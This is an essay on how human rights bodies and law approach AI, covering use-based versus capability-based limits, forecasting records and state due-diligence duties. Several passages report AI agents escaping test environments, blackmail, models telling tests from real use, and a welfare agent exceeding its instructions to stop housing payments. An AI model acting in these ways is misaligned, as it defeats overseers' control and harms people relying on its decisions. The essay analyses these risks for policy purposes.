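Before 2025, human rights bodies that wanted to restrict civilian AI mostly proposed limits on what people do with it. The European Union's AI Act works in the same way. It bans social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and most live facial recognition by police, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A ban on sexual images that people make with AI without the subject's consent takes effect in December 2026. The Next Web points out that the bans in force since February 2025 all concern how people apply AI to other people. None of them limits what a system may be capable of. (The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not forbid them to build any particular ability.)

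A limit on uses assumes that somebody has a forbidden purpose. An employer that uses cameras to read its workers' emotions, for example, has broken the rule. But an agent can escape from its test environment without anyone wanting it to. The benefits agent raised the same difficulty on a small scale, since no official had told it to stop payments. The law can still hold someone liable afterwards, but a list of forbidden uses would have given the office no warning against using the agent.

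A limit on capabilities applies earlier and to a different party, the developer. It forbids building or releasing a system that can do certain things, regardless of its intended use. This changes who can break the rule and when an inspector can detect a violation. Türk's examples, escape and blackmail, are strictly speaking behaviours, from which he concluded that a system has too much capability.

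| What the rule limits | Example | Who breaks the rule | When an inspector can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Emotion recognition at work | The employer | Once the employer buys or uses the system |
| Behaviour | An agent escapes from its test environment | The developer or operator that failed to contain it | When it happens, or in a test designed to provoke it |
| Capability | Release of an agent able to disable a power grid | The developer | In tests before release |

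Human rights organisations had earlier proposed limits on the capabilities of weapons. In 2012, Human Rights Watch proposed a ban based on what a weapon can do without a person. At the November 2025 consultation, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights heard a similar proposal to prohibit weapon systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Fourteen years after the Human Rights Watch proposal, High Commissioner Türk in effect applied this approach to AI in general, including civilian systems.

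He was also taking up an existing campaign. On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that the group wanted governments to have red lines in place by the end of 2026 and an independent body to enforce them.

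The campaign's examples include limits based on how AI is used and limits based on what it can do. The uses listed by CoinGeek, a trade site, are social scoring, mass surveillance and killing without meaningful human control. CoinGeek also lists the uncontrolled release of agents that could attack critical infrastructure, which depends on the agents' capabilities. Combining the two was sensible because many human rights organisations already supported the limits on use and might be persuaded to accept limits based on capability.

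The campaigners defended their proposal as realistic by pointing out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already apply some red lines in their own safety frameworks. This is reasonable evidence that developers can describe a dangerous capability and test for it, but not that they would accept a limit set by others. A company can also rewrite its own framework whenever it wants.

### Objections to capability limits

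Tests can miss a capability. Suppose a treaty forbids the release of agents that can escape from a secure test environment. Inspectors give an agent 1,000 opportunities and it never escapes. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true escape rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, it could escape 3,000 times if customers gave it a million similar opportunities. More tests would reduce the uncertainty only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from use. Users can also give an agent new tools after its release, adding abilities that the inspectors never tested.

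These difficulties weaken the case for a simple pass mark and strengthen the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the Human Rights Committee did with states that want autonomous weapons. At the November 2025 consultation, campaigners proposed requiring the makers of AI products intended for children to show that the products are safe.

**The same capability can do good.** An agent that finds weaknesses in a hospital's computers can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal break in, and a ban on the capability would prevent both. Removing face matching from the general-purpose model that a city's police had bought for translation would stop them from using it to track demonstrators, but also from using it to identify a missing child. Human rights law normally requires a restriction to be proportionate to its aim, and the campaigners asked for this test to be applied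 to AI instead of blanket restrictions. Their example of a blanket restriction was banning children from social media. A system that could disable a country's electricity supply is a very different case, and proportionality could justify a ban if no milder measure would work.

There is reason to limit both the uses of AI and its dangerous capabilities. The Commissioner's experts wanted regulation to focus on what a technology is for. A ban on dangerous capabilities would not have helped the Australians whom the robo-debt scheme wrongly pursued, because its software only averaged their income. But limits on uses do not help with agents that cause harm nobody intended.

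In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business asked what leverage exists if major AI companies decline to take part or comply, and argued that a governance system with no answer would lack credibility. According to The Next Web, the industry has resisted independent verification more consistently than anything else. An inspector who needs a developer's permission to run tests cannot enforce a limit that the developer dislikes, however good the tests are. Only states can remove the need for permission, and in practice this depends on the few states where the leading developers are based.

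### Letters to companies and a Council resolution

Türk wrote to states and leading AI companies on 14 September. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes his warning that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change". He regretted that humanity relied almost entirely on a small number of companies to make the right choices about AI. He urged states and companies to use international bodies to work out how to govern the most advanced models under human rights law.

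Amnesty International had made a similar point to the same companies in *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023), its response to the extinction statement. It found a "brutal double irony" in executives warning about a technology they had created and had the power to make safe, and it referred them to human rights due diligence. Amnesty used the executives' warning to criticise them, while Türk accepted it and asked them to act on it.

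Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already proposed that companies "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had publicly supported him. They were reacting to a public dispute about safety, not to Türk's letter. Companies that coordinate their own slowdown decide how long it lasts and whether they have kept to it, whereas Türk wanted states to agree on the limits and independent bodies to check them.

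On 19 November Türk mentioned the letter again, saying he had urged companies to introduce effective safeguards "before it is too late". In the remarks that Ayobami quotes, he reported no reply. He also said there were still "no common rules to pace or steer AI development". The deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines was then six weeks away.

The Human Rights Council acted more quickly but more cautiously, adopting Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany, who had led the drafting of the Human Rights Committee's text on autonomous weapons, calls the resolution the Council's first on AI and human rights. Earlier resolutions, most recently in July 2025, had dealt with AI as one of several new digital technologies.

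According to La Télé's *IA* (2026), a Swiss news report, states declared that every stage of an AI system's life must comply with international law and that applications that do not respect human rights should be banned. They also wanted a human to control every decision involving AI. The Council will debate AI in June 2027, and OHCHR is to report within a year.

The ban limits uses of AI and is close to the one OHCHR proposed in 2021. La Télé mentions neither limits on capabilities nor the independent verification that Türk had requested a month earlier. The rule on human control suits software that recommends one decision at a time, such as whether to grant a benefit. An agent that takes 400 steps to complete a task may make hundreds of small decisions. Checking each step for one minute would take an official six hours and forty minutes, which would leave the office little reason to use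 the agent. Approving all the steps together would give the official only nominal control.

States could solve this problem by requiring human approval only for steps that affect someone's rights or are irreversible, such as stopping a payment or deleting a file. The developer and the office would have to identify those steps in advance and make the agent stop before each one. This is harder than recommending human control, but it can be built into the software and tested.

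Human rights organisations welcomed the resolution's attention to economic, social and cultural rights and to the environment. In the joint assessment that ISHR published, they regretted that the resolution did too little about AI-enabled surveillance and about freedom of assembly and association, and they wanted stronger wording on groups that already face discrimination. Like the organisations' 2018 reports, these complaints mainly concern how governments and companies use AI.

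States had brought competing proposals on AI to the session, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), but they agreed on a text without a vote. The agreement is less impressive because the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had disengaged from the Council in 2025, as Farge notes. The country with the most influence over these companies had therefore not made even a political commitment.

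## The institutions' expectations compared with forecasts of the time

By August 2018, when Kaye told the UN General Assembly that AGI was "still-distant", AI researchers had put dates and probabilities on the arrival of human-level machines. It is fairer to judge the 2018 reports against these forecasts than against later events, because the reports' writers could have read the forecasts. Some of the forecast dates have since passed, so those forecasts can be checked too.

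### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied in May and June 2016. The main question was when they expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

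Some respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Others gave a probability for each of three dates. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance within nine years, by 2025, and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, by 2061.

Respondents disagreed widely. Those with first degrees from Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected them in 74. The wording of the question mattered even more. A smaller group was asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years. Since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, the two dates should have been close.

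People's answers also implied later dates when they were asked for the probability for a fixed year than when they were asked for the year for a fixed probability. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the researchers averaged the two. The result also depends on how analysts fit and combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the year 2061 is a rough summary of divided opinion.

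### Was "decades away" a reasonable statement in 2018?

Other surveys gave similar dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median answer was even odds by some time between 2040 and 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 296 researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave even odds by 2060. Kaye, Andersen and the campaigning organisations were therefore repeating the ordinary expert view when they called AGI distant.

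The surveys give much less support to ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International's suggestion that AGI might be "entirely implausible", but they can't refute it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual curve assumes the event will happen eventually, so it doesn't show the views of anyone who thinks it never will.

The 2018 reports left out the early end of the range of forecasts. Surveyed researchers had given human-level machines a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 50 per cent chance by 2061. If the chance rose steadily between those dates, it would have reached about 24 per cent by 2038, the earliest date that fits the word "decades". This is a rough calculation and not a figure from the survey, but it means that reports describing such machines as "decades away" dismissed a possibility to which researchers gave about one chance in four.

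At the end of 2025, machines still could not do every task better than people, so leaving out the early dates has not so far made the reports wrong about AGI. The outcome doesn't discredit the one in ten estimate, since an event with those odds usually doesn't happen.

The survey's forecasts for specific achievements were more useful to people drafting rules in 2018. Respondents dated 32 achievements and expected 20 of them within ten years. They thought AI would translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, handle telephone banking at about the same time, and write a high-school essay that earned a high grade by 2026. ChatGPT arrived four years after the reports, and a drafter who had read the survey would have known that software that wrote fluent text was probably less than a decade away, whatever happened with AGI.

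Even this list gave a drafter no sign that one system would soon do most of these tasks, because researchers estimated a date for each task separately. The definition of high-level machine intelligence refers to "machines", so thousands of narrow programs could satisfy it together, and the 2019 definition explicitly requires only that machines be able to do the work "collectively". The surveys had no questions about the rise of general-purpose models, the development that the 2018 reports most needed to anticipate.

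### How researchers changed their minds

Forecasts of when machines would reach human level hardly changed between 2016 and 2019, but forecasts about AI's language abilities moved earlier. The date by which AI was expected to write a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, according to the method Zhang and colleagues used. They suggest that new language-processing techniques may explain the change. Most of their respondents answered in September and October 2019, more than seven months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3.

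Researchers had therefore noticed the improvement in language software well before human rights institutions wrote about it. But their results took more than two years to publish and came out in June 2022, nine months after OHCHR's report on privacy and AI, so OHCHR could not have used them.

Researchers revised their forecasts most after ChatGPT's release. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about 15 per cent of those they had contacted, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They compared the answers with those from surveys in 2016 and 2022.

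| Survey | 10% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in about fourteen months. Like human rights officials, the researchers changed their view after seeing what the new systems could do. In 2023, the gap between their forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations was still 69 years, far larger than any shift between surveys.

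The 2023 survey also covered the duty to explain decisions, a common human rights safeguard. The researchers asked 912 respondents how likely it was that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20 per cent gave this better than even odds. The forecast is a reason not to assume that developers will soon be able to meet the duty. It doesn't count against the duty itself, because a state can refuse to use systems that nobody can explain.

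### How the forecasters scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). They answered 172 questions about dangers to humanity and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions whose answers were known when it was written.

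Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how quickly AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

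A single surprise does not prove that a low probability was wrong. The four results are also weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because they had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Still, the error was large, and the forecasters were not simply cautious about technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, with the median superforecaster's figure 32 times too high and the median expert's 60 times.

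Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, but the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. People who did well were no more or less worried about long-term dangers than people who did badly, so the scores can't settle the dispute over extinction warnings that divided human rights organisations from AI safety campaigners in 2023.

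The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in the narrower field of biosecurity. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that experts and superforecasters thought language models would need until 2030 to gain certain abilities that could raise the risk of a man-made epidemic. Within months, OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

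However, a high test score may matter less in practice than forecasters expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large man-made outbreak in 2028.

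The most recent scoring of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers the 18 months to October 2026 and includes Todd's own predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
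|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes four times in five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
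| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The last forecast in the table came from a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, and less than two years later it proved wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In 2016, researchers had expected it to take 43 years for AI to routinely prove theorems good enough for the top journals, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

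Todd chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months of unusually fast progress may not be typical. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The forecasts would have been more useful to a human rights body worried mainly about mass unemployment than to one worried about what AI could do.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable indicators had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate, but the forecasters were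 unusually bullish, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

Forecasters were still revising their views in spring 2026, when both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They could see how much to revise because they had recorded their earlier forecasts as numbers. Most human rights texts contain no dates or probabilities, so the institutions that published them had nothing comparable to check.

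### The institutions' record

The table below applies the same test to the human rights texts. The interval is the time from a text's publication to the event that confirmed or contradicted it. For an omission or an outdated description, the interval is how long the technology had already existed when the text was published.

| Text | Assumption or warning | What happened | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
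| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Fully autonomous weapons 20 to 30 years away, according to some experts | Türk cited reports that autonomous Russian drones killed three people in August 2026 | About 14 years | Prediction too slow, if the reports are accurate |
| Human Rights Watch, 2016 | Machines "must be programmed in advance" | AlphaGo had learned largely from recorded games and from playing itself | 9 months old | Outdated description |
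| Council of Europe experts, March 2018 | Discretion "cannot be automated" | Language models can weigh the unusual features of a case | Under 9 years | Wrong prediction |
| ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, April 2018 | AGI decades away, or implausible | AGI still hypothetical in February 2026 | Open | "Decades" cannot be confirmed before 2038 |
| Kaye, August 2018 | AI is either narrow or a distant AGI | GPT-3 did many tasks without being AGI | 21 months | Category that no longer fitted |
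| Andersen, November 2018 | Facial recognition will lead to wrongful arrests | Detroit police arrested Robert Williams | 14 months | Correct warning |
| Andersen, November 2018 | Fake videos of leaders may serve as propaganda | A fake Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender | 40 months | Correct warning |
| Committee of Ministers, February 2019 | AI will influence opinions, partly by subliminal and personalised means | AI persuaded people in experiments, mainly with large amounts of information | 7 years | Right about the ability, wrong about the method |
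| Alston, September 2019 | The Dutch SyRI system violates human rights | A court ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life | 5 months | Correct warning |
| OHCHR, September 2021 | Examples cover only software that judges people or what they produce | GPT-3 could write text and do many tasks | 16 months old | Silence |
| Human Rights Council, July 2023 | Generated images are a risk, with no mention of generated text | ChatGPT was in wide use | 7 months old | Silence |
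| Council of Europe handbook, April 2026 | No entry for agents among the technical concepts | OpenAI had been selling an agent since January 2025 | 15 months old | Silence |

Few rows contain a wrong prediction, mainly because the institutions made few predictions. More often, they overlooked or misdescribed systems that already existed. To write about GPT-3 in 2021, OHCHR needed someone to tell it what developers had released since work on the text began, not a forecast. The handbook's drafters needed the same help to define an agent.

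Kaye's case is different because GPT-3 did not exist in 2018. A forecast could have helped him, but he would have had to look for one that covered general-purpose models, since the 2016 survey had no questions about them. He would not have needed a forecast if his definition had left room for systems between narrow AI and AGI.

In their correct warnings, Andersen and Alston described harm that people would do with software that already existed or nearly did, and they knew how police forces, governments and propagandists behave. Human rights organisations have more experience of that behaviour than AI researchers do. The successes in the table come from a longer list of warnings, though, so they don't show how often such warnings come true.

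### Why the institutions missed what they missed

**Limited mandates.** The Human Rights Council had asked OHCHR only about privacy for its 2021 report. UNESCO, which had a much wider remit, mentioned planning, autonomy and automated journalism two months after that report. Both organisations could observe the same technology, so the contrast is good evidence that mandates affected which capabilities they discussed. However, it is only one comparison, and the two organisations differed in other ways. Mandates also do not explain the choice of categories in Andersen's survey, which covered most of the main human rights but still described AI as single-task.

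Rapporteurs and campaigners build their reports from documented cases of harm, and a technology that few people use has produced few such cases. Türk's change of emphasis in 2026 fits this explanation, because he warned of systems escaping their developers' control only after such an incident had become public. The main exception is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which began before there were any victims. It shows that human rights organisations can act before harm occurs, but they seem to do so more readily when the harm is easy to picture, such as a machine killing someone, than when it would come from a general ability such as writing text.

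Researchers and campaigners often treat the near-term and long-term effects of AI as rival subjects. In 2018 and 2023, campaigners complained that advanced AI diverts attention from current problems. These complaints are direct evidence of why some organisations chose to write about existing software. They also help explain why the 2018 reports left out general-purpose models, which fit neither subject.

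AI researchers did not generally see social harms and extinction risk as competing concerns. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of worsening inequality. Thirty-eight per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at one in ten or more. About 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, and support did not change significantly when the definition included finding and reducing bias.

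**Distrust of company claims.** The evidence for this explanation is strong for 2023, when both campaigners and Türk objected to the companies' influence over AI policy, but weak for 2018, when Kaye was responding to popular culture. Companies have a reason to exaggerate, since impressive predictions attract investors, but Todd found that their leaders' recent forecasts were more accurate than those of most independent experts. An institution that distrusted companies could still have used the 2016 survey, in which 82 per cent of respondents worked in universities.

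Cilevičs and a member of the Human Rights Committee admitted a lack of expertise, and the UN gives its rapporteurs little staff support. But the forecasters' record suggests that technical knowledge would have solved only part of the problem. The researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2024 knew far more about AI than any human rights official, and their forecasts for AI in mathematics were off by decades. An engineer on the staff would have been more useful for describing current AI than for predicting its progress.

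The explanation that institutions borrowed definitions has the best evidence, because the footnotes record the borrowing, most clearly in the chain from Floridi's essay to Kaye's report. Borrowing saves time and helps institutions use the same terms, but it also leads them to repeat mistakes they never examined.

Borrowing can spread a correction just as easily. The Council of Europe's negotiators brought generative AI into their treaty by borrowing the OECD's definition, which specialists had just updated. The essay behind Kaye's statement, by contrast, was already two years old.

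## When human rights law requires states to act on foreseeable harm

A state can violate human rights by ignoring a danger it should have foreseen, whereas an institution that makes a poor forecast about AI breaks no rule. Human rights treaties require states to protect people from harm by others, as well as not to cause harm themselves. The duty to protect depends on what the authorities could have known beforehand, so a prediction can trigger it before anyone is hurt.

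### The foreseeability tests

The usual test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' October 1998 judgment in *Osman v. The United Kingdom*. A London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In 1988 he shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had enough warning to stop him.

The judges held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities "knew or ought to have known at the time" of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people from someone else's crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. They rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count, so authorities cannot escape the duty by failing to look for risks. The words "at the time" mean that authorities are not judged in hindsight. If the danger came from AI,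 a court would ask which tests and forecasts existed when the authorities made their decision.

The family lost this part of the case. The police could have searched Paget-Lewis's home or tried to have him detained under mental health law, but the judges were not persuaded that either step would have prevented the shooting. They also accepted that the police had to respect the presumption of innocence. The duty must not place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, and not every claimed risk triggers it.

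The Osman test requires an identifiable victim and an immediate danger. It applies directly when a woman shows the police that her former husband has threatened to kill her and is using an AI agent to find her new address. A survey in which researchers give AI a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe does not meet the test, because it identifies neither a victim nor an immediate danger.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, which also contains the 2018 passage on autonomous weapons, sets a wider test, under which states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from companies. The victims need not be identifiable, and a state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The Committee limited the duty to reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden.

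The Committee also wanted states to prepare, where necessary, for disasters such as hurricanes, radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". If a government's own testers found that a new agent could shut down hospital computers, the Osman test would probably not apply, since nobody could say which patients were in danger. The Committee's test would apply whether the attacker was a criminal using an agent or an agent that had escaped its operator's control, so the Committee did not need to foresee agents in 2018 for its test to cover them.

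Under the same general comment, states must regulate activities on their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. This could matter a great deal for the United States, home to many of the leading AI developers and a party to the treaty the Committee interprets. But American governments have long denied that the treaty obliges them to protect people in other countries, and general comments are not binding.

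Neither test specifies how probable a harm must be. Courts can therefore weigh a small chance of many deaths against a large chance of a few, but a government cannot tell in advance which forecasts oblige it to act.

### How climate projections became legal evidence

Climate cases raised the question of whether a projection about a whole population over decades could support a legal duty. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned a complaint by four women and an association of more than 2,000 older women, whose average age was 73. According to the court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), sixteen of the seventeen judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

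The judges first assessed the evidence, giving particular importance to reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, because it has strict procedures for choosing studies, reviewing drafts and correcting errors. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened had disputed the IPCC's findings. The judges therefore accepted as fact that climate change was a serious current and future threat to human rights, and that the projected risks were lower if warming stayed within 1.5°C. They did not demand certainty, and cited a finding that climate change increases deaths from heat, in which the IPCC had only "medium confidence".

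Causation was harder to establish, because Swiss emissions are a small part of the world's. The judges said a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, even without proof that the harm would otherwise not have happened. If this reasoning applied to AI, a small country could not refuse to regulate it on the grounds that the leading developers are elsewhere, since it can still control what its own police and welfare offices buy.

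The judges then measured Swiss policy against the projections. In 2009 the Swiss government had reported that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent between 1990 and 2020, even to limit warming to between 2 and 2.4°C. Swiss law required a cut of 20 per cent, and the country averaged a cut of about 11 per cent between 2013 and 2020. Voters rejected a new law in 2021, leaving a gap in the rules. The judges decided that states should set a date for carbon neutrality, calculate how much they may still emit, adopt intermediate targets and update those targets using the best available evidence. They left states little freedom over the aim but a lot over how to achieve it.

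The judges rejected the complaints of the four individual women because heatwaves had not affected them severely enough, and wrote that a person can claim to be the victim of a future risk only in exceptional cases. The projections therefore helped an association acting for a large group, but not its individual members. The judges did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

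Two international courts followed in 2025 with advisory opinions, which explain the law but do not bind states as a judgment would. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) at the request of Chile and Colombia. The court also relied mainly on the IPCC, and it required states to act with "enhanced due diligence". States must assess risks in depth, use the best available science, monitor the results of their measures and supervise companies. Celorio (2025) writes in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* that the opinion made history by setting this standard.

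The Inter-American judges also wanted measures ambitious enough "to avoid the worst climate scenarios". A state that plans only for the most likely outcome would not meet this requirement. The 2018 reports on AI, which treated AGI as distant, took roughly that approach.

The International Court of Justice issued its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* in July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. ASIL also notes that the judges found parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence when they take climate measures. According to IISD's *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action*, the judges treated 1.5°C as the agreed temperature goal and noted that scientists do not consider even that safe.

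The opinion, published in full by the United Nations, includes a history of scientific warnings. In 1979 a world conference of experts thought it "plausible" that more carbon dioxide would contribute to gradual warming. By 1985 scientists from 29 countries had concluded that greenhouse gases would probably be the most important cause of climate change over the next century. Dated public warnings like these make it hard for a state to argue later that it could not have known, even if the first ones were tentative.

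### OHCHR's 2026 report on AI

OHCHR applied this reasoning to AI in a June 2026 report to the Human Rights Council (A/HRC/62/33). As García Salamanca describes in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, OHCHR relied on an existing duty, due diligence, rather than proposing a new one for AI. International courts had developed that duty in disputes such as Trail Smelter, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States, and Corfu Channel, over mines that British warships struck in Albanian waters. OHCHR considered the Inter-American opinion the most advanced judicial account of due diligence and applied the opinion's enhanced standard directly to AI.

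OHCHR wrote that AI is hard to supervise because it is opaque, works at great scale, depends on large amounts of data and has supply chains that span many countries. AI agents make the opacity worse because several of them may interact without human direction. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre adds that states need due diligence that can detect the indirect and cumulative effects of multiple agents.

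For example, a welfare office's AI agent might flag a man's file for possible fraud. His bank's agent detects the flag and freezes his account, and his landlord's agent detects the missed rent and starts an eviction. Even though the man loses his home, separate assessments of the three agents could find nothing wrong, because each may have followed its instructions.

This was a clear advance on the narrower picture of AI in OHCHR's 2021 report. But in García Salamanca's account, agents matter because people cannot explain what the agents do together, not because of the danger Türk raised that September, that agents might escape their developers' control.

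OHCHR argued that states "know or ought to know" about risks that the scientific literature already documents. Its examples were biased algorithms, discriminatory results and errors caused by automation. These have all happened many times, so a government that buys a fraud detector today cannot claim that discrimination by the system was unforeseeable.

The same reasoning can cover some harms that have not happened yet. When a company reports that its agent escaped from a test environment, it documents a risk before the agent has injured anyone. A government that later connected a similar agent to its power grid could hardly claim that it did not know of the risk. A forecast about an ability that no system has shown is a weaker basis for a duty, because it is evidence only that some experts expect the risk.

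Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. States adopted it for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and it later entered human rights law. For example, the European Court of Human Rights referred to it in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide.

OHCHR applied the principle to policing, border control, welfare and military uses of AI. If a state cannot adequately assess or reduce a system's risks in these areas, it may have to do without it. In some cases it should prohibit a use altogether, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary from a civil society project on digital policy. García Salamanca reads this as effectively requiring the state to prove that a system is safe, rather than requiring the people affected to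 prove harm. The Human Rights Committee's condition on autonomous weapons and OHCHR's 2021 moratorium had already put the burden on the state. The 2026 report gives that approach a firmer legal basis by deriving it from due diligence.

OHCHR's list includes welfare, so it would have covered the benefits office whose agent stopped a woman's housing payments. If nobody could establish how often the agent exceeded its instructions, the office would have had to keep it away from the payment system or not use it at all. The Framework Convention leaves each state to decide whether to impose such restrictions.

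The report is weaker on the companies that build AI. Its high-risk areas are all government activities, and they don't include training more capable agents. OHCHR asked states to regulate companies throughout the supply chain, and it wanted supervisors to be able to demand independent audits in higher-risk contexts. But if a supervisor examines an agent only when a border agency wants to buy it, the examination will come too late to prevent an escape during testing.

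The report also does not explain how to make an unwilling or poorly equipped state carry out the assessments. García Salamanca points out that the report ends by recommending OHCHR's advisory services and proposes no binding means of enforcement. A national court could still use the report to decide what a government should have known, and that may be its most practical effect.

### How far the climate analogy goes

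| | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the projections | Physical models and many decades of measurements | Trends of a few years and experts' judgement |
| Body that reviews the evidence | The IPCC, founded in 1988 | A UN panel whose preliminary report came out in July 2026 |
| Limit agreed by states | 1.5°C of warming | None |
| Harm so far | Tens of thousands of early deaths from heatwaves in Europe since 2000 | Many wrongful decisions about individuals, but no catastrophe |

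Projections have been much better for climate change than for AI. The experts who met in 1979 reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was increasing by about 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the concentration would have been about 20 per cent higher by 2024. The actual increase was about 26 per cent, so even a crude extrapolation was useful after 45 years. For AI, extending the measured trends gives widely different results after only two years, and many forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress.

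Even a correct forecast of AI capability would not be a forecast of harm. Climate scientists can compare temperatures with death records from past heatwaves, but nobody has comparable records of what happens when thousands of highly capable agents have access to payment systems and power grids.

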